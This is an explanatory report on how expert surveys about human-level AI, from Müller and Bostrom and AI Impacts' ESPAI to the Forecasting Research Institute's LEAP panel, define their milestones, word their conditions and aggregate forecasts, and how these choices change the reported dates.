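# How expert surveys define human-level AI, and the conditions attached to their dates

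## The parts of a question about when human-level AI will arrive

Surveys about human-level AI ask people who know the field to estimate when machines will be able to do the work that humans do. The practice is about half a century old. In 1973, Donald Michie, an early British AI researcher, reported on a poll that asked sixty-seven British and American computer scientists how many years would pass before computers showed the intelligence of a human adult. Müller and Bostrom (2016) recount his results in *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*. Zhang, Dreksler and colleagues (2022) counted nineteen surveys of this general kind in *Forecasting AI Progress*.

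Researchers have no agreed test for "human-level", so each survey team writes its own definition. The teams also differ in what they tell respondents to assume, how respondents give their answers and whom they invite. Readers who don't know these choices can learn little from a survey's date.

### One question, taken apart

AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, ran the Expert Survey on Progress in AI (ESPAI) with collaborators in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024. Its central question concerns "high-level machine intelligence", or HLMI. The *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023) defines HLMI as existing once "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". It tells respondents to ignore any aspect of a task in which being human is an advantage in itself, such as acceptance as a jury member, and to "think feasibility, not adoption". In a separate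 sentence, it tells them to assume that "human scientific activity continues without major negative disruption". Half of the respondents then give the number of years until HLMI has a 10%, a 50% and a 90% probability of existing, and the other half give the probability that it will exist in 10, 20 and 40 years.

The whole item has four parts. The milestone is the level of performance whose date respondents forecast. In this item, machines must do every task without human help, and do it better and at lower cost than humans. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *AI Impacts Survey*, called this a very high bar and pointed out that it covers all tasks, both physical and intellectual. A machine that wrote better legal briefs than any lawyer but could not rewire a house would not meet it, and neither would a machine that did both at twice the cost of human workers.

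The condition clause sets out what respondents should assume when they answer. In ESPAI, it is the sentence about scientific activity, which this report calls the disruption clause.

Questions use one of two answer formats. In a fixed-probabilities question, respondents give a year for each probability the survey team lists. In a fixed-years question, they give a probability for each year listed.

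In 2023, AI Impacts emailed people who had published the year before at five leading AI conferences or in one journal. The emails reached 18,459 working addresses, and 2,778 people answered at least one question, a response rate of 15%. To keep the questionnaire short, AI Impacts put most questions to a random subset of these people, and the HLMI result is based on 1,714 answers.

In *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues combined those answers into a single curve, which reaches 10% in 2027 and 50% in 2047. Stated in full, the finding is roughly that in October 2023, researchers who had recently published at six prominent venues gave, on average, a 50% chance that by 2047 someone could build machines able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, provided that science continued without major disruption.

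Two news headlines left out or changed parts of the question. PYMNTS's *AI Experts Predict Human-Level Intelligence Could Arrive by 2047* omits the condition and replaces the 50% probability with "could". It appeared in October 2025, the same month as the journal paper, when the answers were already two years old. VentureBeat's *Survey says there's a 50% chance AI beats humans at all tasks* keeps the probability and the word "all", but "beats" suggests an actual event, while the question was about what could be built. The VentureBeat article also presents the definition of HLMI as the respondents' own, although AI Impacts gave it to them.

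Specialists also overlook parts of the question. ESPAI's companion question about occupations, on the "full automation of labour" (FAOL), gives respondents the same instruction to think of feasibility. But in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a review from the policy institute RAND, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) wrongly say that FAOL requires economic deployment as well as capability. In one passage they also give ESPAI's HLMI a definition from Müller and Bostrom's survey, which describes a machine that would be much easier to build because it need only carry out most professions as well as a typical human.

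### Probabilities spread over years

An ESPAI respondent gives three points on a curve rather than a single date. If a researcher answers 10% by 2030, 50% by 2045 and 90% by 2085, she thinks there is a 40% chance that the milestone arrives between 2030 and 2045, a 40% chance that it arrives between 2045 and 2085, and a 10% chance that it comes later or never. These chances, laid out over the years, form a probability distribution. Survey authors usually plot the running total, called the cumulative distribution, which starts near zero and can only rise.

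Her median year is 2045, the year her running total reaches 50%. She considers arrival as likely before that year as after it, and she should not be surprised if the true date is 2036 or 2070. Someone who has to have safeguards ready in case the technology comes early will care more about the 10% point than the median, and in the 2023 ESPAI result the 10% point is twenty years earlier.

Unlike a single yes-or-no forecast, a full curve also shows how close a forecaster came. Zhang and colleagues give the example of a forecaster who thinks an event very likely to happen by 7 July, but it happens on 14 July. She scores badly on a yes-or-no question with a 7 July deadline, but a curve gives a probability for every date, so readers can see that she was only a week out.

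"Median" can also mean the middle answer in a group, and reports of these surveys switch between the two meanings. Müller and Bostrom asked each respondent for the year at which HLMI would have a 50% probability. The median of their answers was 2040, and the mean was 2081. The mean was later because respondents could choose years as late as 5000 but none earlier than the present. For example, if five respondents said 2030, 2035, 2040, 2060 and 2200, the median would be 2040 and the mean 2073, mostly because of the one who said 2200.

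ESPAI's 2047 is the median of what Grace and colleagues call an aggregate forecast, which they made by fitting a smooth curve to each respondent's three points and then averaging the curves. If one respondent gives 80% by 2040 and another gives 20%, the average is 50% by 2040, which neither of them believes. Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, notes that both the fitting and the averaging require the analyst's judgement. The averaging also hides a good deal of disagreement. Grace and colleagues plot a random selection of individual curves behind the aggregate one, and the curves scatter widely. The narrow band of uncertainty around the 2023 aggregate reflects the large number of respondents, not agreement among them.

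### Conditions, and things that could be built

A conditional probability is the probability of one thing given that another holds. For example, suppose there are a hundred equally likely futures. In eighty of them science continues undisturbed, and HLMI exists by 2047 in forty of those eighty. In the other twenty a disaster interrupts research, and HLMI exists by 2047 in only two. The probability of HLMI by 2047, given undisturbed science, is forty out of eighty, or 50%. The overall probability is forty-two out of a hundred, or 42%. ESPAI respondents give a conditional probability, and AI Impacts does not ask them how likely the condition is, so their answers alone are not enough to calculate the overall probability.

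Respondents on the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which the Forecasting Research Institute has surveyed repeatedly since 2025, gave both a probability and a conditional date. In April and May 2026, the Institute asked for the probability that, before 2100, more than half of the panel would agree that artificial general intelligence (AGI) exists. It then asked in what year this would happen if it happened at all. The Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports median expert answers of 80% and 2050. Half of 80% is 40%, so the experts' unconditional probability that this happens by 2050 is roughly 40%, although medians taken from a group do not multiply exactly. The report's heading for this result gives the 2050 median without stating the condition that it happens at all.

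Feasibility, by contrast, is a restriction within the milestone itself. A thing is feasible once somebody could build it, whether or not anyone does. In its shorter questions about single tasks, AI Impacts counts a task as feasible if one of the best-resourced laboratories could achieve it in under a year if it chose to. Suppose that in 2035 a laboratory could build a system that does all of a bookkeeper's work for less than a bookkeeper's wage, that 3% of firms use such a system that year, and that half of firms use one by 2050. The feasibility date is 2035, but respondents who think only of their own accountant's office may well give a date closer to 2050.

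The gap between the two dates is uncertain. Sarma and colleagues cite research on the electrification of American factories, where productivity gains came two to four decades after the first adoption. By contrast, they note that ChatGPT reached 100 million users within two months of its launch. They conclude that an AI researcher who forecasts AGI by 2030 and an economist who forecasts no major effect on jobs until 2045 can both be right.

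### The main surveys since 2009

Müller and Bostrom describe two small surveys that preceded theirs. Baum and colleagues ran one at a conference on AGI in 2009, and Sandberg and Bostrom ran the other at a different conference in 2011. In 2019, Zhang and colleagues surveyed authors from two machine-learning conferences, NeurIPS and ICML. AI Impacts' *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2022) notes that Zhang's team changed many of the questions from 2016, whereas the 2022 survey repeated almost all of them word for word.

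| Year and survey | Who was asked | Milestone | Condition | Median |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *History: answers from before 2025* | | | | |
| 2009, Baum and colleagues | Participants in an AGI conference | Passing the Turing test (imitating a human in conversation) | None in Müller and Bostrom's summary | 2040 |
| 2011, Sandberg and Bostrom | Participants in the Winter Intelligence Conference | Human-level machine intelligence | No global catastrophe halts progress | 2050 |
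| 2012–13, Müller and Bostrom | Participants in AGI and philosophy-of-AI conferences, Greek AI researchers, much-cited AI authors | High-level machine intelligence | Disruption clause | 2040 |
| 2016, ESPAI | NeurIPS and ICML authors | High-level machine intelligence | Disruption clause | 2061 |
| 2019, Zhang and colleagues | NeurIPS and ICML authors | Human-level machine intelligence | None for the main sample | 2060 |
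| 2022, ESPAI | NeurIPS and ICML authors | High-level machine intelligence | Disruption clause | 2060 |
| 2023, ESPAI | Authors from six AI venues | High-level machine intelligence | Disruption clause | 2047 |
| *Current* | | | | |
| 2026, LEAP | AI scientists, industry leaders, policy researchers, economists | Artificial general intelligence | Before 2100, most of the panel agrees that it exists | 2050 |

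Only the three ESPAI rows in the last column show how expert opinion has moved, because only there did the question stay the same. Müller and Bostrom's respondents in 2012–13 and ESPAI's in 2016 both forecast "high-level machine intelligence", and their medians are twenty-one years apart, but the earlier definition required only machines as good as a typical human in most professions. Zhang and colleagues' 2060 matches ESPAI's 2060, but their milestone left out up to a tenth of economically relevant tasks. The groups also differ greatly in size, and the 2009 survey had twenty-one respondents.

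The table omits two surveys, Walsh (2017) and ESPAI's 2024 round. Walsh asked both specialists and laypeople about HLMI in *Expert and Non-Expert Opinion about Technological Unemployment*, and *Forecasting Transformative AI* (2019) gives the laypeople's median as 2039, far earlier than the specialists'. In *FAQ* (2025), Katja Grace, who leads ESPAI, still described the results of the 2024 round as forthcoming.

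### Who uses the dates

Sarma and colleagues name three groups who plan around such forecasts: government officials, investors and the heads of AI laboratories. Grace argues that these people cannot avoid guessing. A government that decides whether to speed up a technology or regulate it carefully is already acting on a view of the future, and she would rather it consulted the guesses of many informed people than relied on its own unspoken ones. She also advises treating the survey's numbers as rough estimates.

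Different decisions call for different dates. A dangerous capability can do harm before many people have access to it, so Sarma and colleagues would tie safety measures to what machines can do, while labour and education policy can follow what employers adopt. They also report on wargames from 2024 in which participants acted out a government's response to AGI. The policies participants recommended varied greatly with how they defined AGI and how much warning they thought they had.

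A small reporting error can change which quantity a survey result appears to describe. The Forecasting Research Institute first published one LEAP result as the probability of rapid AI progress by 2030. According to a reader's comment under *Introducing LEAP*, the Institute restored the question's wording after a critic objected. The question asked experts to predict what share of the panel would say that a rapid scenario best matched events, and the average prediction was 23%.

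Wording makes an even larger difference in ESPAI. In the 2023 survey, respondents asked about all tasks gave a date of 2047, while those asked about all occupations gave 2116. A ministry that used the occupations date for human-level AI would think it had 69 more years to prepare than one that used the tasks date.

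## Defining the milestone

Early surveys asked when machines would match human intelligence. Most later ones ask when machines will be able to do human work, a question that respondents seem readier to accept. In 2006, the organisers of AI@50, a conference at Dartmouth College, asked the audience when machines would be able to "simulate learning and every other aspect of human intelligence". Of the 123 people who voted, 50 said in more than fifty years and 50 said never. Müller and Bostrom, who published these votes, asked their own respondents six years later about machines that could do human professions. Only 4% ticked "never" when asked for the year by which there would be a 50% chance of such machines. The wording probably explains some of the gap, but it can't explain all of it because the two audiences were different.

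Müller and Bostrom had such resistance in mind when they wrote their question. They thought "human-level intelligence" too elusive, and they avoided "artificial general intelligence" and "singularity" because respondents would associate these terms with particular groups and opinions. They coined "high-level machine intelligence" instead and defined it by what a machine can do. For *Forecasting Transformative AI*, Ross Gruetzemacher and two colleagues surveyed people at three AI conferences in 2018. They were studying "transformative AI", meaning AI that replaces humans in at least half of economically useful work, but they kept even that term out of the questionnaire.

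A definition in terms of work still leaves its author with several choices. Five survey teams made them as follows.

| Survey | How much work | Compared with whom | Cost limit | Physical work | State of the machine |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Müller and Bostrom, 2012–13 | "most human professions" | "a typical human" | None | Included | Exists |
| ESPAI, 2016 to 2023 (Grace and colleagues) | "every task" | "human workers" | Cheaper than humans | Included | Could be built |
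| *Forecasting Transformative AI*, 2018 | 50%, 90% or 99% of the tasks "humans are currently paid to do" | "a typical human" | None | Included | Could be built |
| Zhang and colleagues, 2019 | ">90% of all tasks" that are economically relevant | "the median human paid to do that task" | None | Included | Exists |
| LEAP, 2026 (Forecasting Research Institute) | "at least 90%" of the useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation | "the 90th percentile professional human employee" | Five times human cost | Left out | On sale |

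Respondents saw the wording in the table, but summaries of the surveys often differ from it. The abstract of Zhang and colleagues' paper uses the phrase "every or almost every task humans are able to do currently". That phrase includes unpaid tasks, such as raising one's own children, and omits the comparison with a median paid worker. The main text of the Forecasting Research Institute's report on LEAP gives the definition in the table, but a footnote describes AGI as a commercial system that beats "the top human performance on the vast majority of non-physical work tasks". A system could outperform nine in ten professionals and still fall well short of top human performance.

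### How much of human work

Müller and Bostrom later realised that the word "most" could refer to most of the professions that exist or to the professions in which most people work. Suppose a country has 1,000 professions and machines can do 600 of them, but those 600 employ only a fifth of the workforce. The machines have reached the milestone on the first reading but are well short of it on the second.

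"Every task" avoids this ambiguity, but then one task that is hard to automate can delay the date. Gruetzemacher's team measured how much the last few tasks affect forecasts by asking the same people about several thresholds. The median respondent gave a 50% chance that AI could do half of paid human tasks within 10 years, 90% of them within 25 years and 99% within 50 years. The step from 90% to 99% therefore takes 25 years, as long as the rise to 90% from the 21.5% of tasks that the median respondent thought AI could already do in 2018. Of the 164 people who completed the survey, 15 gave answers for the 99% threshold that the team took to mean "never", compared with five for the 50% threshold.

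A percentage of tasks also requires a way to count them, and none of the five definitions includes one. Drafting a contract could be one task or thirty. The definitions also don't specify whether a task that occupies millions of people all day should count for more than one that a few specialists do once a year. Two careful respondents could therefore agree about what machines will be able to do in 2040 but disagree about whether that amounts to 90% of tasks.

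LEAP's 90% threshold applies within each occupation. In an economy with a hundred desk occupations of fifty tasks each, a system might do every task in ninety-five occupations and none in the other five. It would do 95% of all tasks, enough to meet a threshold that pools the whole economy, as Zhang's does, but it would fail LEAP's definition because of the remaining five. However, LEAP leaves out electricians, nurses and cooks, whom the other four teams include, so neither LEAP's definition nor Zhang's is simply harder to meet than the other.

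Surveys also differ on whether a single machine must be able to do all the work. In Zhang's question, machines need only be "collectively" able to do it, so a thousand specialised programs would count. LEAP's question is about a single AI system. Gruetzemacher's team asked about both a collection of systems and a "broadly capable" system, meaning a single algorithm that can do a wide variety of tasks. For 90% of human tasks, the median forecast was 25 years for a collection of systems and 32.5 years for a broadly capable one. For 99%, it was 50 years for both. Perhaps respondents thought that nobody could reach the last few per cent without a general system, though the team's fitted curves still show a gap of about six years.

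### Which human

One of the experts Müller and Bostrom surveyed wrote back that they could not say what a "typical human" was, and answered only after being persuaded. The objection was reasonable, because a typical human cannot remove an appendix or fly an airliner, so a machine that did these jobs "at least as well as a typical human" might do them disastrously. Most respondents presumably pictured a typical surgeon or pilot instead. Zhang's definition makes this comparison explicit by specifying the "median human paid to do that task".

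Of the remaining two definitions, LEAP's sets a higher bar than Zhang's, and Grace and colleagues' is vague. In a ranking of 1,000 translators, a machine would have to beat about 500 to meet Zhang's standard and about 900 to meet LEAP's. Grace and colleagues write only "human workers", which could mean the average worker or all workers. Someone who takes it to mean all workers is forecasting a machine that outperforms the best translator, the best roofer and the best trial lawyer.

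Human performance also changes, not least because people use AI themselves. LEAP fixes its standard at what professionals could do in 2025, but ESPAI's definition has no such date. It requires the machines to be "unaided" but doesn't specify whether the human workers are too. If the comparison is with an accountant in 2040 who uses an AI assistant, a machine that only matches the assistant will not outperform her, so each improvement in AI also raises the standard. A respondent who instead imagines an accountant in 2023 without the assistant will give an earlier date.

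### Cost, human help and availability

ESPAI requires machines to be cheaper than human workers. LEAP allows inference costs (the costs of running a trained system) of up to five times the cost of equivalent human labour. If running costs halved every year, a system at LEAP's limit would meet ESPAI's condition in a little over two years, so the two dates would be close. If costs stopped falling, a system could meet LEAP's condition for decades without meeting ESPAI's. LEAP's limit also differs between questions. An earlier question about AI progress by 2030 counted a capability only if it cost no more than a human professional's salary for the same working time.

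Müller and Bostrom, Gruetzemacher's team, and Zhang's team set no cost limit. Read literally, their questions cover a machine that does a clerk's work for a million dollars an hour.

The word "unaided" appears only in ESPAI's definition. It rules out a translation program whose output an editor must correct, and a coding system that needs an engineer to break the project into pieces first. Such help is easy to overlook in a test, because someone has already done part of the job before the task reaches the machine. OpenAI built a benchmark from work tasks in 44 occupations, and its model GPT-5.2 matched industry experts on it, yet the economic effects remained muted. Epoch AI's *How close is AI to taking my job?* attributes this to the way benchmark tasks are chosen. Testers want to run benchmarks automatically and often, so they choose clean tasks with a definite end, and results on such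 tasks carry over poorly to the messy ones that fill a working day.

Finally, a definition can require that the system be on sale. LEAP's does, so a laboratory that built a system meeting all of LEAP's other conditions but kept it for its own staff would not have reached the milestone. ESPAI's milestone requires only that someone could build the machines, so it could have been reached years earlier.

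### Whether respondents notice the wording

In *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), the report on the first ESPAI survey, Grace, Salvatier and colleagues say they started from Müller and Bostrom's definition and made it more demanding. They add that surveys with easier definitions should, other things being equal, produce earlier dates. Respondents who see several definitions together do give earlier dates for the easier ones. This happened in Gruetzemacher's survey and in Baum and colleagues' 2009 survey of AGI conference participants, whose medians were 2030 for passing the school exams of a nine-year-old, 2040 for the Turing test and 2045 for research worthy of a Nobel prize. But presenting several definitions together tends to encourage people to spread out their answers. Gruetzemacher's questionnaire even presented the thresholds in ascending order, on successive pages.

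Comparisons between surveys show a much weaker pattern. Walsh reused Müller and Bostrom's definition in *Expert and Non-Expert Opinion about Technological Unemployment*, and his AI and robotics specialists gave medians of 2061 and 2065. ESPAI's respondents in 2016 gave 2061 for machines that do every task better and more cheaply. Grace and colleagues call Walsh's question "almost identical" to theirs and treat the agreement as a sign that their result holds for experts outside machine learning. By their own account of the two definitions, though, Walsh's milestone was easier, so his respondents should have given earlier dates. Either his specialists expected slower progress in AI than ESPAI's respondents did, or many people in both groups ignored the definition and answered a general question about human-level AI.

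Zhang and colleagues come closer to a fair test because they used two definitions in one study. Newly invited researchers answered the question about more than 90% of economically relevant tasks, and their combined forecast reached 50% in 2060. Another 49 people, who had taken part in ESPAI in 2016, again answered its question about every task, and their combined forecast reached 50% in 2076. The sixteen-year gap is in the expected direction, but it is weak evidence because the second group was small and also received the disruption clause, which the newcomers did not.

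Zhang and colleagues also compare the newcomers' forecast of 2060 with a 2016 forecast of 2058, which they recalculated from ESPAI's data, and conclude that expert opinion had been stable. But the newcomers were forecasting an easier milestone. If they took its definition seriously, the similar dates suggest that researchers had become more cautious in the three years between the surveys. Otherwise, the dates are weak evidence about either milestone.

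### One system under five definitions

A hypothetical AI system can do 95% of the non-physical tasks in every desk occupation, and does them better than nine out of ten professionals. It needs no supervision, and any firm can buy it. It has no body, so it cannot do physical work such as wiring a house, and it costs three times the wage of the person whose work it does.

| Definition | Reached? | Why |
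|---|---|---|
| Müller and Bostrom | Unclear | The price doesn't matter, but someone must decide whether desk professions are "most" professions |
| *Forecasting Transformative AI*, 50% of tasks | Unclear | Yes if the system's desk tasks make up at least half of all paid tasks |
| *Forecasting Transformative AI*, 90% and 99% | No | Too much paid work is physical |
| Zhang and colleagues | No | Too much paid work is physical |
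| ESPAI (Grace and colleagues) | No | It cannot wire a house, it misses some desk tasks, and it costs more than a person |
| LEAP (Forecasting Research Institute) | Yes | It exceeds 90% in every desk occupation and costs less than five times as much as human labour |

The "no" for the 90% thresholds depends on physical tasks making up more than a tenth of paid work. That seems safe to assume, since so many people build, cook, clean, nurse or drive for a living.

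A change in price affects only two of the definitions, ESPAI's and LEAP's. If the system cost half a worker's wage, it would still fall short of ESPAI's milestone because of the house. If it cost six times the wage, it would no longer meet LEAP's definition. If the original system still cost three times a worker's wage but had a robot body that could do nearly all physical work as well as a typical tradesman, it would meet the definition in Müller and Bostrom, the 50% and 90% thresholds in *Forecasting Transformative AI*, and very probably the definition in Zhang and colleagues. Its price alone would still keep it from meeting ESPAI's milestone.

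This imagined system would outperform most of the millions of office workers it competed with, and employers who valued quality or speed above cost would buy it. Yet a researcher who expected exactly this system in 2035, and nothing better until 2060, should give LEAP a date of about 2035 and ESPAI a date of 2060 or later.

### Letting people decide

ESPAI's questions don't specify how to decide whether machines have reached a milestone, which matters only if someone wants to score the answers. A forecasting tournament, which scores its forecasts, needs a rule. The rule could be a written test that anyone could check, or panel resolution, in which the milestone counts as reached when a named person or most of a panel says it has been.

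The Forecasting Research Institute used both in 2022, in a tournament on threats to humanity with 80 superforecasters and 89 experts. Hadshar's *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?* reports that the written test required a single AI system to pass a two-hour Turing test against people trying to catch it out, answer questions across many fields, solve programming problems like those employers set in interviews, and learn the Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge* within 100 hours of play. The median forecast for such a system was 2060 among superforecasters and 2046 among nine AI experts.

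For the other question, participants estimated the probability that Nick Bostrom, the philosopher who ran the 2012–13 survey with Müller, would affirm that AGI exists. The superforecasters' medians were 1% by 2030, 20.5% by 2050 and 74.8% by 2100. The AI experts' medians were 9%, 46% and 87%, but only five answered. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* lists the question among those with a 2030 deadline.

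A written test doesn't depend on anyone's opinion, but somebody has to run it. One team in the tournament warned that the question might never resolve if AI researchers chose a different game, and another doubted that anyone would aim for exactly these four abilities in one system. A laboratory with a system that could pass might not bother to test it on a video game from 1984. A system can also pass a test without having the ability the test was meant to represent, and none of the four parts here involves doing a job.

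A human judge can take everything into account, including abilities that nobody thought of when writing the question. But forecasters then have to predict the judge's decision as well as the technology. One tournament team listed "Nick Bostrom Convincing" as a possible obstacle, alongside catastrophes and slow scientific progress. A judge may have private standards or be unwilling to commit publicly. Forecasters also could not rely on anyone who was already an adult in 2022 to give a verdict in 2100.

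After the tournament, the Institute asked participants directly about AGI, which it now defined as cheap AI that can fully substitute for human labour or that transforms the economy to a comparable degree. The median superforecaster gave this a 13% chance by 2070. Those who had also answered the Bostrom question had given a higher chance, 21%, that he would affirm AGI by 2050. Perhaps they expected Bostrom to accept a weaker standard than full substitution. They may also have been inconsistent, as Hadshar suspects. About 26% of superforecasters gave AGI by 2070 at least a 50% chance, yet about 38% agreed that AGI would arise within fifty years, nearly the same period. The later survey offered no reward for accuracy, and more superforecasters answered it than the question about Bostrom.

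### The majority rule

LEAP combines the two methods by requiring most of its panellists to agree that a system meets the written definition. One strict or lenient judge therefore cannot decide the outcome alone, and the written definition limits how far the panellists' judgements can differ.

Even so, a forecast of a vote is not a forecast of the thing the panel votes on. titotal, in *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey*, works through the difference using LEAP's question about rapid AI progress by 2030. Take a respondent who believes that rapid progress has a 23% chance. She thinks that if it happens, there is a 90% chance that the panel will say so, and that if it doesn't, there is still a 20% chance that the panel will wrongly say it has. The probability that the panel declares rapid progress is then

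0.23 × 0.90 + 0.77 × 0.20 = 0.36.

She should answer 36%, and a reader who took this for her opinion about AI would overstate it by more than half. When a respondent is nearly certain, the same misreading understates her opinion. If she were 95% sure that AGI would exist before 2100 and trusted the panel to the same extent, she should answer about 87%.

The question about rapid progress was even more awkward, because it asked what share of the panel would choose that description. The best answer depends on how the Institute scores it. Our respondent might expect 90% of panellists to choose "rapid" in one future and 20% in the other. Her best answer would be the weighted average, roughly 36%, if scoring is based on squared errors, but 20%, the share in the more likely future, if it is based on absolute errors. titotal doubts that many people do such sums during a long survey, and reports that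 one superforecaster admitted answering a simpler question than the one asked.

The LEAP team defended the design by arguing that people in 2030 may disagree about how fast AI progressed, so nobody could score a direct question about it, whereas the panel's votes can be counted. Ezra Karger, one of the team, added that a respondent who will say "rapid" whatever happens can still make an informative prediction of what other panellists will say, and the Institute can reward that respondent for getting it right. titotal grants the value of scoring but replies that a single number can reflect two different beliefs. A respondent who answers 50% may think that rapid progress is an even bet and that the panel will judge it correctly, or may think that the panel votes more or less at random. titotal suggests asking people for their own probability first, then adding a question about the panel that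 the Institute can score.

The majority rule also affects the date, because LEAP's respondents give the year in which they expect the panel to agree. If a qualifying system went on sale in 2040 but half the panel remained unconvinced until 2043, the correct answer would be 2043. The panel of 2043 would also include many people who joined after the forecasts were made, and they might be easier or harder to persuade.

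### The objection that AGI is not a milestone

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, think a better definition would not make AGI a useful milestone. In their 2025 essay *AGI Is Not a Milestone*, they argue that if AGI were as momentous as people say, its arrival would be obvious, yet observers were already disputing whether existing models qualified. They contrast it with the first nuclear explosion, which was unmistakable and had immediate strategic consequences. In their view, no level of AI capability marks a similar break. Economic effects depend on firms building products around AI and reorganising their work, which takes decades, so an announcement that a laboratory has built AGI would give businesses and governments no particular reason to act.

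The imagined desk system supports the first part of their argument, since it counts under some reasonable definitions but not others. Epoch AI's example supports the second, because models matched experts on a work benchmark and the economy hardly changed. But the benchmark covered tidy, easily tested tasks, whereas ESPAI's milestone covers every task, without human help and at lower cost. A machine that met that standard would remove most of the practical reasons for slow adoption that Epoch AI describes. The objection therefore applies more to loose uses of "AGI" than to a milestone as demanding as ESPAI's, though even ESPAI's respondents are forecasting what could be built, not its effects on the economy.

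One alternative is to replace the single threshold with a scale. In 2023, researchers at Google DeepMind proposed levels of AGI that start at the performance of an unskilled person, rise through the 50th, 90th and 99th percentiles of skilled adults, and end above the performance of any human. They rated the breadth of a system's abilities separately. Gruetzemacher's thresholds of 50%, 90% and 99% form another kind of scale, which gives planners three dates instead of one. But defining each level still means choosing a human to compare with and a way of counting tasks, so a scale requires more choices than a single threshold.

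The other alternative is a profile, which gives each ability its own date. ESPAI already contains something like one. In 2023, Grace and colleagues asked when AI could do each of 39 tasks, from folding laundry to building a payment website, and collected about 250 estimates for each. A profile can show that machines will probably write good code long before they can do electrical work, which a single date would not show. But a profile is also more work for respondents, and no one in that survey answered questions about more than four of the tasks. Nor can readers work out from 39 separate dates when machines will be able to do nearly everything.

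Survey designers don't claim to have found the right threshold. Grace and colleagues say they wanted to capture the notions of "human-level AI" that people were already discussing. A LEAP researcher has argued that no single question can meet every reasonable demand, and that readers should therefore consider the panel's questions together.

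## Stating the conditions

A respondent who understands the milestone still has to decide what kind of future to assume. She may think machines could do every human task by 2045 if research continues as it does now, but that a war will probably delay them until 2060. The condition clause determines which date she should give. Survey designers have used three main clauses since 2011, and a group of forecasters added a fourth in 2026 while also arguing for a pause in AI development.

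### From catastrophe to disruption

Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom wrote the oldest of these clauses for their 2011 survey, which 35 people at the Winter Intelligence Conference answered on paper. Baum and colleagues' 2009 survey had used a condition about research funding. The 2011 question, which Müller and Bostrom reprint, opens with "Assuming no global catastrophe halts progress" and asks for the years by which human-level machine intelligence has a 10%, 50% and 90% chance. Read strictly, the clause rules out only a global catastrophe that stops progress. A respondent who expected a regional war, or a long shortage of funding without a catastrophe, should have given later dates to account for it.

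Müller and Bostrom wanted answers they could compare with earlier surveys, and Sandberg helped them word the questionnaire, dated September 2012. But they changed the condition, asking respondents to assume that "human scientific activity continues without major negative disruption". The paper gives no reason for the change, which widened the range of events that respondents should ignore. For example, ten years of deep cuts to research budgets would not be a global catastrophe, but they could well be a major negative disruption.

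A clause that excludes more causes of delay should produce earlier dates. Müller and Bostrom's median was indeed earlier, at 2040 compared with 2050 for Sandberg and Bostrom. But the surveys also differed in their milestones and audiences, so the clause may not have contributed to the difference.

AI Impacts adopted the 2012 disruption clause for ESPAI in 2016 and kept it in 2022 and 2023, although the survey's question about occupations does not include it. The best-known dates for human-level AI are therefore all conditional on that clause.

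### Kruel's interviews

The clause about beneficial development comes from a much less formal project by Alexander Kruel, who posted as XiXiDu on LessWrong, an online forum whose members had long discussed the dangers of advanced AI. Kruel emailed questions to researchers and published their replies. Gyrodiot (2020), in *XiXiDu's AI Risk Interview Series*, dates the interviews to 2011–2013. LessWrong's *Interview series on risks from AI* lists 36 participants, most of them computer scientists, along with a few outsiders such as the mathematician Timothy Gowers. Kruel told them he wanted to find out how aware academics were of risks from AI, so the date of human-level AI was only one of his questions.

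An early version of that question copied Sandberg and Bostrom's almost word for word, including the clause about a global catastrophe, and asked about "roughly human-level machine intelligence". Below it, Kruel added a remark in probability notation that made the answer conditional on "no wars", "no disasters" and "beneficially political and economic development". These conditions differed from the question's. A war between two countries need not be a global catastrophe, so respondents should have allowed for one if they followed the question, but assumed there would be none if they followed the remark.

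Three researchers replied to this version in the first batch. Brandon Rohrer, an engineer at Sandia National Laboratories, gave 2032, 2052 and 2072 for the three probabilities. Tim Finin, a computer scientist at the University of Maryland, gave 20, 100 and 200 years. Pat Hayes, an AI researcher, would not give a date. He argued that machines are better than humans at some things and worse at others, so nobody can measure them on a single scale like sea level. In the next batch, Nils Nilsson of Stanford replaced the milestone with one he could answer. According to a comment under *Q&A with experts on risks from AI 2*, he asked himself when AI would do around 80% of jobs at least as well as humans.

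Several researchers in the first batch declined to answer or to have their answers published. One of them, like Hayes, objected to the milestone. This person expected a series of separate human-level abilities, some of which machines already had, and saw no single event to put a date on. Nobody in that batch commented on the condition.

Kruel's condition should have mattered to at least one of them. Later in the same interview, he asked which threat to human survival would most damage their own long-term goals. Rohrer named new variants of existing viruses and bacteria, so his 2052 should exclude the danger he considered most serious. Hayes feared that global warming would disrupt society so badly that present-day civilisation might not survive. He gave no date, but the condition would have required him to ignore this risk if he had. Finin's last answer assumes two centuries without a catastrophe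 that halts progress and, if he followed the remark, two centuries without war.

On the discussion page for LessWrong's *Interview series on risks from AI*, Kruel says he twice asked the forum's members to improve his questions, and changed them both times. Many of their suggestions concerned the phrase "human-level", which had led several researchers to picture a humanlike robot and dismiss the question. One commenter on Nilsson's batch proposed asking about a system "about as good or better (perhaps unevenly)" at work such as programming, engineering and research. Kruel's final milestone is very similar, describing AI that is "roughly as good as humans (or better, perhaps unevenly)" at programming, engineering, mathematics and science. A system that was excellent at mathematics but only adequate at engineering would still qualify, and it would not need to hold a conversation or lay bricks.

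Kruel also changed the condition. One member wanted him to go back to Sandberg and Bostrom's wording so that readers could compare the two sets of answers. Instead, he moved the beneficial-development clause from the remark into the question, which now began "Assuming beneficial political and economic development and that no global catastrophe halts progress", and dropped the words "no wars". Because he changed the milestone and the condition together, comparing early and late answers reveals little about the effect of either change.

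Kruel also revised his question about extinction after a commenter pointed out that it could mean either the probability that someone builds a dangerous AI and it kills everyone, or the probability that it kills everyone if someone builds it. The final version specifies the second. Someone who thinks such an AI has a 10% chance of being built, and would certainly kill everyone if it were, would answer 10% to the first question and 100% to the second.

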